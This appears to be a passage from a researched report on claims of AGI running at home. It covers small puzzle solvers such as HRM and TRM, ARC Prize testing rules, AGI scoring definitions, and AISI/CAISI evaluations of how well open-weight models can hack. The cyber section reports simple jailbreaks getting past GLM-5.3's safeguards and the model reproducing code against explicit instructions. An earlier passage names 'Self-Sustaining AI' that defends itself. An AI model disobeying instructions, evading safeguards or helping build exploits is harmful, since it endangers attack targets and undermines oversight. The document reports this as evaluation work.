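- They varied how often the model could feed its answer back in and improve it. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refining during training.
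- They removed 560 of the 960 puzzles used in training and kept only the 400 that HRM would have to solve. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so practice on other puzzles had helped only a little.
- They reduced the number of rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each puzzle. The developers had used 1,000 copies, but 300 worked almost as well.

HRM was trained on the solved examples in the test puzzles, which every contestant may use, but it never saw the answers it had to produce. A person looks at the examples while solving a puzzle, whereas HRM got only the unsolved grid and an identification number, and had to have learned during training which rule belonged to that number. It can't attempt a puzzle with a new number until somebody trains it again. For 100 puzzles, training and solving together took more than nine hours and cost $148.50.

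HRM is therefore closer to a method for making hundreds of small puzzle-solving programs than to a reasoner that people can ask questions. It has no language and can act only on a grid, so it would be nearly harmless even if it ran on every home computer.

An examiner should check the score an inventor reports separately from the inventor's explanation for it. Testing mostly confirmed HRM's score, but showed that the hierarchy that supposedly produced it contributed little. An inventor who is wrong about why a system works may also be wrong about what else it can do.

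### An even smaller model

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI lab in Montréal dropped the comparison with the brain and kept the refinement. The result was the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with two layers and about 7 million parameters. As Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, explains, it works with three sets of numbers: the question x, the current answer y, and z, which acts as a page of working notes. On a Sudoku, it goes through these steps:

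1. Start with the puzzle x and a standard starting value for y and z.
2. Update the notes six times: z ← f(x + y + z).
3. Update the answer once: y ← f(y + z).
4. Do steps 2 and 3 three times in total. This is one round.
5. Run up to 16 rounds, each starting from the y and z that the last one produced.

The same network, f, does both jobs, and it can distinguish them because only the notes formula includes x. During training, the program compares y with the correct solution after every round and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve a partly wrong answer. The 16 rounds use the network 16 × 3 × 7 = 336 times in total. Each use applies two layers, so the answer passes through 672 layers of computation, though the computer stores only two.

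This also means a tiny model may still need a lot of computation to run, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. TRM solves up to 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle and takes a vote among the answers. Training it for ARC took about three days on four data-centre chips and would probably take weeks on one gaming card.

TRM beat HRM on all four tests, but no single version of it had all the best scores:

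| Test | HRM | TRM with attention | TRM without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | 40.3% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | 5.0% | 7.8% | 2.4% |

Attention lets a transformer work out which parts of its input are relevant to each other. The version without it uses fixed connections between cells. These suit a Sudoku's 81 cells, but the version that was best at Sudoku did not solve a single maze, which has 900 cells. Even the scores within one column come from separately trained networks, whereas a competent adult can attempt both puzzles with the same brain.

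The comparison with language models is also less impressive than it looks. DeepSeek's R1 solved none of the Sudokus, but ordinary programs solve them easily, and Wang and colleagues used one such program to measure how hard their puzzles were. TRM's achievement is learning to solve them from so few examples.

TRM's results also don't suggest that a general system could be this small. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and halved the repetitions to keep the computation similar, the Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. The larger network probably overfitted, learning the peculiarities of its 1,000 training puzzles instead of the general method. A tiny network does well when there is little to learn, but a system that can draft contracts and plan experiments has to know far more.

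### What other systems have achieved

Other people have built small puzzle-solvers that run on hardware a private person can buy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a system slightly older than HRM with only 76,000 parameters. It starts from scratch on each puzzle, takes about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070 gaming card and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer in an hour and a half on an RTX 5090 and matched TRM's score. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with 30 seconds of processor time per task.

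TRM's direct successors have improved more slowly on ARC. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged TRM's answer and notes into one and reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

Language models produced the much larger gains. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), four teams passed 85% in the results announced on 4 December 2026, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. All the winning systems are open source and run without an internet connection.

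*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, built from a 176-billion-parameter Alibaba model by deleting some of its experts and compressing the rest to three bits per parameter. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test candidate programs for transforming the grids, and another agent revises their answers. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. On the contest's provisional leaderboard, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, using four data-centre cards for 12 hours, and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, using one workstation card for nine hours.

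At three bits each, 176 billion parameters need 66 GB before any are deleted. Both machines had 96 GB of graphics memory, three times as much as the largest gaming card. If a supposed home AGI runs on a workstation card like that, a good score on ARC-AGI-3 is no longer a sign of a secret breakthrough, because the owner could have downloaded a winning entry. A good score on a 24 GB card would still be surprising.

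### A company that set its own criteria

HRM's developers chose tests that other people had designed or could repeat. When Integral AI, a Tokyo company, announced an "AGI-capable" model in December 2025, it instead defined the term by three criteria of its own. The model must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar areas without existing data or human help, do so safely and reliably, and use about as much energy as a person learning the same skill, or less.

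Anybody with an electricity meter could check the energy criterion on a home computer. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 100 hours of practice uses 2 kilowatt-hours. A gaming card drawing 450 watts uses that much in under five hours. Even CompressARC uses too much energy by this standard. If its card draws 200 watts, the card uses about 40 times as much energy on a puzzle as the brain of a person who solves it in five minutes.

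But the result depends on what counts as learning. At 450 watts, the 570 years that one gaming card would need to train a 30-billion-parameter model would use more than 2 million kilowatt-hours. If the company may leave out the energy used in earlier training, a model that took a huge amount of energy to train can look efficient. If the company must include it, the person's childhood should count too, at roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours for 20 years of brain activity. Energy use also has little to do with generality, since a system that could learn any job using ten times as much energy as a person would fail the criterion and still change the world.

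No one outside Integral AI appears to have tested its model. That doesn't make the claim false, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. By contrast, outsiders had HRM's code and knew within months which of the claims about it to believe.

### How to test a home system

ARC Prize has one set of rules for its contest and another for verifying other results. Together they cover most of what a fair test needs. ARC Prize did not write them to test systems on a stranger's desktop computer, so the third column of this table is inference and not part of its rules.

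| Requirement | What ARC Prize's rules state | What a home test should add (inference) | False claim it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden connection | Contest entries have no internet access | Examiners install the system on a computer they bought themselves | The "home" system is passing questions to a data centre |
| Unseen tasks | Hidden tasks determine the score | Some tasks are of a kind the inventor has never seen | The system has memorised answers or learned one format |
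| Fixed computing limits | A verification run may take 12 hours and cost $10,000 | One named graphics card and a time limit for each task | The system "runs" at home, but needs weeks or rented machines |
| Human baseline | People and AI systems take the test under matching conditions | Competent adults get the same tasks, tools and time | "Human-level" only means better than other AI |
| Inspection of the code | Reviewers audit the code, and the full solution must be public | Examiners also look at the training data and any bundled models | A "new algorithm" is a downloaded model or a set of hand-written answers |
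| Repetition by others | Anyone can rerun an entry from one notebook | Separate groups do several runs with fresh tasks | The inventor has reported the best of many attempts |

ARC Prize lets systems submitted for verification use the internet and call commercial models, so a verified score doesn't show that a system works by itself, but its contest rules forbid remote models. In an earlier contest, ARC Prize also offered to run some entries on home hardware, using a single RTX 5090 for eight hours.

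ARC Prize checks for memorisation by using hidden tasks and comparing the hidden score with the public one. It accepts a gap of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 3 on ARC-AGI-2. HRM's gaps were 9 and 3, so it would only just have passed. But hidden tasks can still resemble material a model was trained on. ARC Prize (2025) found that a Gemini model used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a puzzle without being told that the numbers stood for colours or that this was an ARC task. Its training data probably included a lot of ARC material. This is the reason for adding entirely new kinds of task, which HRM could not attempt without retraining.

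Whether a model outperforms people can depend on the human baseline. On the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average online worker solves 77% of the public ones. TRM's 45% beat several famous language models but was far below both human baselines. On ARC-AGI-2, about 75% of the individuals who try a task solve it, so Chen's 91.25% is probably better than an average person would do. That is remarkable for an offline system, but it covers only one kind of puzzle.

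Repetition is the requirement people are most likely to skip, and ARC Prize itself uses a single run for its verified scores. Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice on the same Sudokus with the same settings. Both networks peaked at about 88%, but by the end of training one had fallen to 84.6% and the other to 70.0%, so a developer could honestly report any of these numbers after a single run. Repetition can also help the inventor. The same researchers found that TRM's original code had marked some correct maze paths as wrong when it made altered copies for training, and fixing this raised the score from 85.3% to 94.5%.

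Publishing the code is harder to recommend for a real AGI than for a puzzle solver. ARC Prize makes contestants release their solutions before they get their official private scores. If the AGI claim were true, anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the system under the same rule before anybody knew what it could do. It would be safer for a few examiners to inspect the code in confidence and keep the computer disconnected, which would also limit the damage if the system behaved badly. Fewer people could then repeat the test, so the examiners would need to include some who expect the claim to fail.

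They should start with the quickest check, which is to install the system on a clean computer with no network connection. This takes an afternoon and would immediately show whether the system relies on a remote model. Writing new tasks and recruiting people to try them takes weeks, and is worth doing only if the system still works offline.

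## Definitions that score a system against human abilities

ARC Prize's games and puzzles test only a small part of what a competent adult can do. Testing the rest requires a list of human abilities and a way to score each one, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides both. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on a scale where 100% means AGI. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

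### From intelligence tests to an AGI Score

The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on another, which suggests that both tests measure a common ability.

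The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as reasoning and short-term memory. The broad abilities correlate with each other, so the theory puts a single general factor, called g, at the top.

According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of their co-authors. They left out six, mostly physical or sensory ones such as touch and smell, and built ten domains from the rest, each worth 10 points.

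| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving an unfamiliar problem | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list in one's head | 2 | 4 |
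| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting a diagram or video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Following speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues split the points in each domain among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, they give 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and the 1 point for adaptation, which involves inferring a sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong".

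The most striking result is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage. To earn these points, a system might have to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or apply a formatting rule agreed on earlier that week. Both models stop learning when their training ends, so without outside help they start every conversation with no memory of previous ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave the choice of questions to the grader, who can use the best tests available at the time. They recommend rewording questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. Because the questions aren't fixed, a developer can't easily train for the test, but two honest graders may give the same system different totals.

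The pass mark is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a person who has mastered every ability on the list. Many graduates would presumably fall short, but testing them would be needed to find out by how much. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing attempts to measure AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

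### What a 2026 model might score

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and there appear to be no published AGI Scores for 2026 models. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, but these numbers can't be converted into AGI Scores.

Some of GPT-5's gaps have probably closed since then. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC-style puzzles as a test of reasoning, and GPT-6 scores nearly perfectly on the first two sets. That could add at most three points to the total score. A model with no long-term memory storage would score at most 90%, even with full marks in the other nine domains.

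In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott (2025) considered how hard each gap would be to close. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of them. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9%. Models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the problems as text, so part of their apparent weakness in reasoning came from difficulty interpreting images.

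Memory storage was the exception, and Khoja and Hiscott thought it would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model that scored above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, Khoja was more confident in this forecast because of newer models.

Whether any current system has long-term memory depends partly on what counts as memory. Greg Brockman was willing to count notes that a system writes to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". They say that a model that rereads a very long record of past work is using working memory to make up for missing long-term storage, and that this becomes impractical over weeks. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.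 A home inventor whose system relies on a folder of notes will probably be challenged on this point, and examiners can settle much of the dispute by running the test for a month.

### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores because the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed changing how the scores are averaged so that a strength in one domain can't fully make up for a failure in another.

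Fourati uses the generalised mean. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Low scores count for more as the number p falls. At p = 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. At p = 0, where the formula doesn't work, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, Mₚ is the harmonic mean. Fourati's final measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

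Suppose one home system scores 90% in all ten domains, and another scores 100% in nine and zero in memory storage. Both have an ordinary average of 90%. A generalized mean with p = 0.5 averages the square roots of the scores, then squares the result. The first system still gets 90%, but the second gets 81%, because its square roots are nine 10s and a zero, which average 9.

| Value of p | Even system | System with one zero |
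|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 81% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 90% | 25% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 90% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 90% | 38% |

The 25% depends on the number used in place of a zero score. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, and a negative p would mean dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The table uses one millionth of full marks. With a number a thousand times smaller, the same system would score 13%. The figure in the last row depends much less on this choice and would be about 36% with a true zero.

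By this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published one.) Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores of between 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the measure, because the two percentages measure different things. For example, GPT-6's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 is not evidence that it can retain information from one week to the next.

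The strict measure also makes every domain essential. A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else, and would get the same 38% as the forgetful machine. Nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Dividing the list more finely makes the problem worse. When Fourati applied a geometric mean within the auditory domain, GPT-5's 60% fell almost to zero, partly because the model scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. Fourati is right that a total can hide a crippling gap, but an examiner has to judge which gaps are crippling, and the ten separate scores are more useful for that than any average.

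### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

Psychologists value a short test for what it predicts. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards can probably also hold other things in working memory, such as complicated instructions. A language model may manage the digits easily because the whole string is still in its input, so its success may show little more than that it can reverse digits.

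*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that using CHC scores for machines requires separate evidence that the scores mean the same thing as they do for people. It cites a study that ranked language models by their results on psychological tests written for people. The ranking did not match the models' behaviour on related tasks, and models that scored as more sexist or racist on the tests tended to behave less so. This is a reason for caution about CHC scores but does not refute them, because a model can easily learn to give approved answers to a questionnaire about attitudes, while the ability to solve an equation is harder to fake.

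Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, uses "general intelligence" as psychologists do, to mean the correlation between abilities across many people, not the number of abilities one person has. He looked for the same pattern in 39 AI models from 2019 to 2025, treating the models as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. He calculated how much of the difference between models a single combined score could explain.

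In people, the share is usually 40% to 60%. Krakauer found 90% for the 19 models that had results on all five of the main benchmarks. He acknowledges that this is partly because newer models are better at everything than older ones, so he also compared models from the same period, using four benchmarks. The share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, after reasoning models appeared. A second factor seemed to separate skill at long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall. He concludes that models have begun to specialise.

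The last group has only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. The drop could also come from nearly every model getting close to full marks on a benchmark, because the remaining differences are then mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. His method also treats models as if they were separate people, although companies train them on much of the same text and design them with the same benchmarks in mind.

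Later evidence suggests otherwise. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with seven categories of cognitive task, found that models with high overall scores in 2026 were strong in most categories and differed only slightly in their patterns of strengths and weaknesses. But many of its tasks combine several abilities, so scores in different categories would correlate anyway.

Even if Krakauer is right, Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly reply that their definition doesn't depend on the correlation. A system that could do everything on the list would be as versatile as an educated adult, whether or not other models with good memories also tended to be good at mathematics. But while an examiner can reasonably test a few of a person's abilities and guess the others, a machine has to be tested on every ability, especially if it uses a new algorithm and resembles no known system.

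### General over which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is an unfinished sentence. To complete it, someone has to state which tasks they mean, how often each one comes up, how they measure success and what resources the system may use. Generality is then an average:

generality = sum over all tasks of (how often the task comes up × how well the system does it)

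Suppose a home system succeeds at 95% of desk work but only 25% of tasks that involve calming or persuading people. If desk work makes up nine tenths of the tasks, the system scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 25 = 88%. If the two kinds are equally common, it scores 60%. Neither mixture is the correct one, and Majumdar doesn't think the phrase "human-level" settles which to use, because people differ enormously and each is good mainly at what their own surroundings require.

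Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, provided the change can bring in tasks on which the system fails badly. If an examiner replaces 1% of the tasks, the average can fall by at most one percentage point, so the verdict changes only for a system that was already near the pass mark. But slightly altering every task can lower the average much more. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic. The models' scores dropped sharply, though a person would hardly have noticed the difference.

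A further proof shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The argument is related to Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about the behaviour of other programs. It also applies to a system judging itself, so a home AI's claim to be AGI doesn't prove that it is. But the proof rules out only a perfect method that works on all systems. An examiner can still get good evidence about one system from a finite set of tasks with time limits, which is how people rate chess programs.

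Hendrycks and colleagues supply some of what Majumdar's sentence leaves open. They chose the tasks and weighted the ten domains equally, although they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that their examples are all in English. They set no limit on computing power, so a test of a home system would have to add one. Aguilera Briones defends the list because psychologists fixed its structure in advance, which prevents anyone from passing by choosing favourable tests afterwards. That helps when the person making the claim also arranges the demonstration, but it doesn't show that a system will cope with situations outside the list.

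### Levels, profiles and a test from 1911

In 2023, a Google team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that grades systems instead of giving a single yes or no. As *AGI Defined* explains, the grades depend on how well a system performs and how general it is. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. The next two levels correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top level is superhuman. The team classed the leading models of 2023 as "emerging AGI".

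Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts by itself. The same competent system could therefore be a tool in one home and an agent in another, depending on how each owner sets it up.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, built on this in March 2026. They list ten faculties, which overlap with those of Hendrycks and colleagues but also include attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. They would treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness, so excellent mathematics couldn't make up for a poor memory. This answers several objections to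 an average, but so far it is a plan, and Burnell and colleagues say good tests are still missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

Shane Legg, who co-wrote that paper, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. It can't keep failing at things most people find easy, though it doesn't have to be brilliant. The owner of a home system would probably mean something close to this by "about as good as a competent adult".

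Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a far harder test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. A system that passed could not have found the answer in its training data, provided that the data included no later text. Failure would mean little, since almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

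The test would also distinguish between the two versions of the home claim. A compressed copy of a large laboratory's model already contains information about relativity, and its owner probably can't afford to train a replacement from scratch. Someone who had found a cheap new training method could train another model using only books that predate relativity.

### One home system, several verdicts

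Suppose the system from the earlier example, which keeps nothing from one session to the next, runs on one gaming graphics card. It earns full marks in nine of the ten domains and answers questions when its owner asks.

| Definition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90%, close to AGI but not there |
| Fourati | About 38% |
| Burnell and colleagues | A significant weakness in memory, whatever its other results |
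| Levels of AGI | At least "competent" at most tasks, but only a tool |
| Minimal AGI | Probably not, because people typically remember yesterday |
| The 1911 test | Unknown until somebody trains it again on old texts |
| ARC Prize | Not AGI, because it can't learn a skill that takes longer than one session |

Every row scores the same system, and the scores differ mainly because of how much weight they give to its lack of long-term memory. An owner who wanted publicity could truthfully say the system was 90% of the way to AGI, while a sceptic could truthfully put it at 38%.

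It is hard to tell from any of these verdicts how dangerous a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and give separate names to several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. These include "Pandemic AI", which could create a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on infrastructure, and "Self-Sustaining AI", which could keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. A system might be able to do one of these things and still be very bad at an ordinary human skill such as music.

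The AGI Score is a poor guide to such abilities because its weights are meant to cover the human mind evenly. Planning counts for one point, the same as keeping a beat. A third of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing. Those gains would help a fraudster who imitates voices but make little difference to someone writing malicious code. The score also leaves out what a system tends to do with its abilities.

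A system that reached minimal AGI and no more would have roughly the skills of an ordinary person. Very few of the billions of people with those skills could cause a catastrophe alone. The danger would come from running many copies, or from a few skills far above the ordinary level, which a test of typical ability doesn't measure. The 1911 test is more relevant to the second possibility. A system that could make a discovery like Einstein's might also invent a weapon that nobody has prepared for. But most harmful projects don't require a discovery on that scale, so failing the test wouldn't show that a system is safe.

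Long-term memory is probably the ability on the list that matters most for a long attack, because an intruder has to build on earlier days' work. Hendrycks and colleagues have good reasons to discount a workaround when they ask whether a system has human abilities, but a break-in does the same harm whether the system kept the password in its parameters or in a text file. If the owner of a system without long-term memory gave it a folder for notes, its AGI Score might not change at all, but the system could resume an unfinished attack the next morning. An examiner who is worried about harm should therefore test the system with the folder, the internet connection and every other aid that its owner could add.

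## Hacking ability in models anyone can download

Hacking is a good test of whether capability alone makes an AI dangerous, because the AI doesn't need goals of its own. The user chooses the target and the purpose, and the model only has to be good enough to help. Researchers can also measure hacking ability safely by letting models attack imitation computer networks.

Most attacks use a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues,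 2026) explains that Anthropic worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to combine them into complete attacks. Within five months of the announcement, a Chinese company had published a model with similar abilities for anyone to download.

### How far open models trail the frontier

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older models from American companies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

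One was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from February.

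The other was an attack on an imitation company network of about 20 computers. The attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was bad at carrying out long plans. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, according to Kumail Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

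AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It puts less weight on the 7-month figure because it had only a few networks to test on. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier.

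It is less clear that the gap is still shrinking. The US standards agency NIST estimates that GLM-5.3, the next version, lags by about four months, but *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates six to seven. The evaluators used different tests, so a difference of a few months may reflect the choice of test as much as the models.

The open models also cost less to run. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't get as far. On narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so someone who rented their own servers would pay a different amount.

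AISI's networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and it thinks its figures slightly understate their ability.

Readers can also mistake a score for the share of attacks that worked. The ExploitBench benchmark gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from causing a crash to running any code. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. In a later CAISI test, Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, earned 32%. Because early milestones also earn credit, this does not mean that 32% of its attacks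 worked.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but withheld the parameters for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model. Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at the consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be chance (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

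A success rate of 12% may sound low, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

Real attempts are not independent, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others. Twenty attempts at a very hard flaw might all fail, but an attacker who doesn't care which flaw works can try another.

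Other results put GLM-5.3 further behind. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because Mythos Preview was four months old when GLM-5.3 came out, and the best models had improved in that time.

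Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after the testers had explicitly told it not to. This is a reason to be careful with any result based on publicly known flaws, because a model that has memorized a published exploit can pass the test without being able to attack anything new.

GLM-5.3 came with safeguards, including training to reject malicious requests. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

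Even strong safeguards would not protect a downloadable model for long, because people who have its parameters can often remove the safeguards. Z.ai's two weeks of testing could delay the risk, but the company could not undo publication, which AISI stresses is permanent.

### Free to download does not mean small

Cyber Security News' *China's New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* says that anyone can run GLM-5.2 on "standard consumer-grade hardware". This confuses open weights with small size. Even at four bits each, GLM-5.2's roughly 753 billion parameters would nearly fill the memory of twelve 32 GB gaming cards. CAISI ran the model on data-centre chips at eight bits per parameter, which takes twice as much memory.

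Colibrì, the program that reads GLM-5.2 from disk, lets a home computer run the model, but starts at no more than 0.1 tokens per second. AISI allowed each attempt at the network attack 100 million tokens, which would take about 32 years at that speed. Much of the total is probably old text that the model rereads, which a computer can process faster than it writes new text. Even if this made the whole run a hundred times faster, it would take nearly four months.

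An attacker doesn't have to wait, because they can rent data-centre chips by the hour. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues that downloading a model isn't enough without computing power and suitable tools, according to 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*. He is right that the file does nothing on its own, but AISI's prices suggest computing power is a small obstacle for anyone with a credit card. The shortage of skilled people to build and direct the tools is probably a larger one.

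Open weights and small size affect different people's ability to prevent harm:

| | Fits on one gaming card | Needs a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | Qwen3.8-27B. No company sees what a private user does with it. | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The company renting out the server might notice an attack. |
| The developer keeps it secret | A home inventor's unpublished AGI. Only the inventor can misuse it or stop it. | Mythos Preview. The developer can choose its users, monitor them and ban them. |

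The downloadable models with the best-documented hacking ability all need large machines. Someone who claims to have AGI at home might have a small, secret model, the kind outsiders know least about.

### What home-sized models might be able to do

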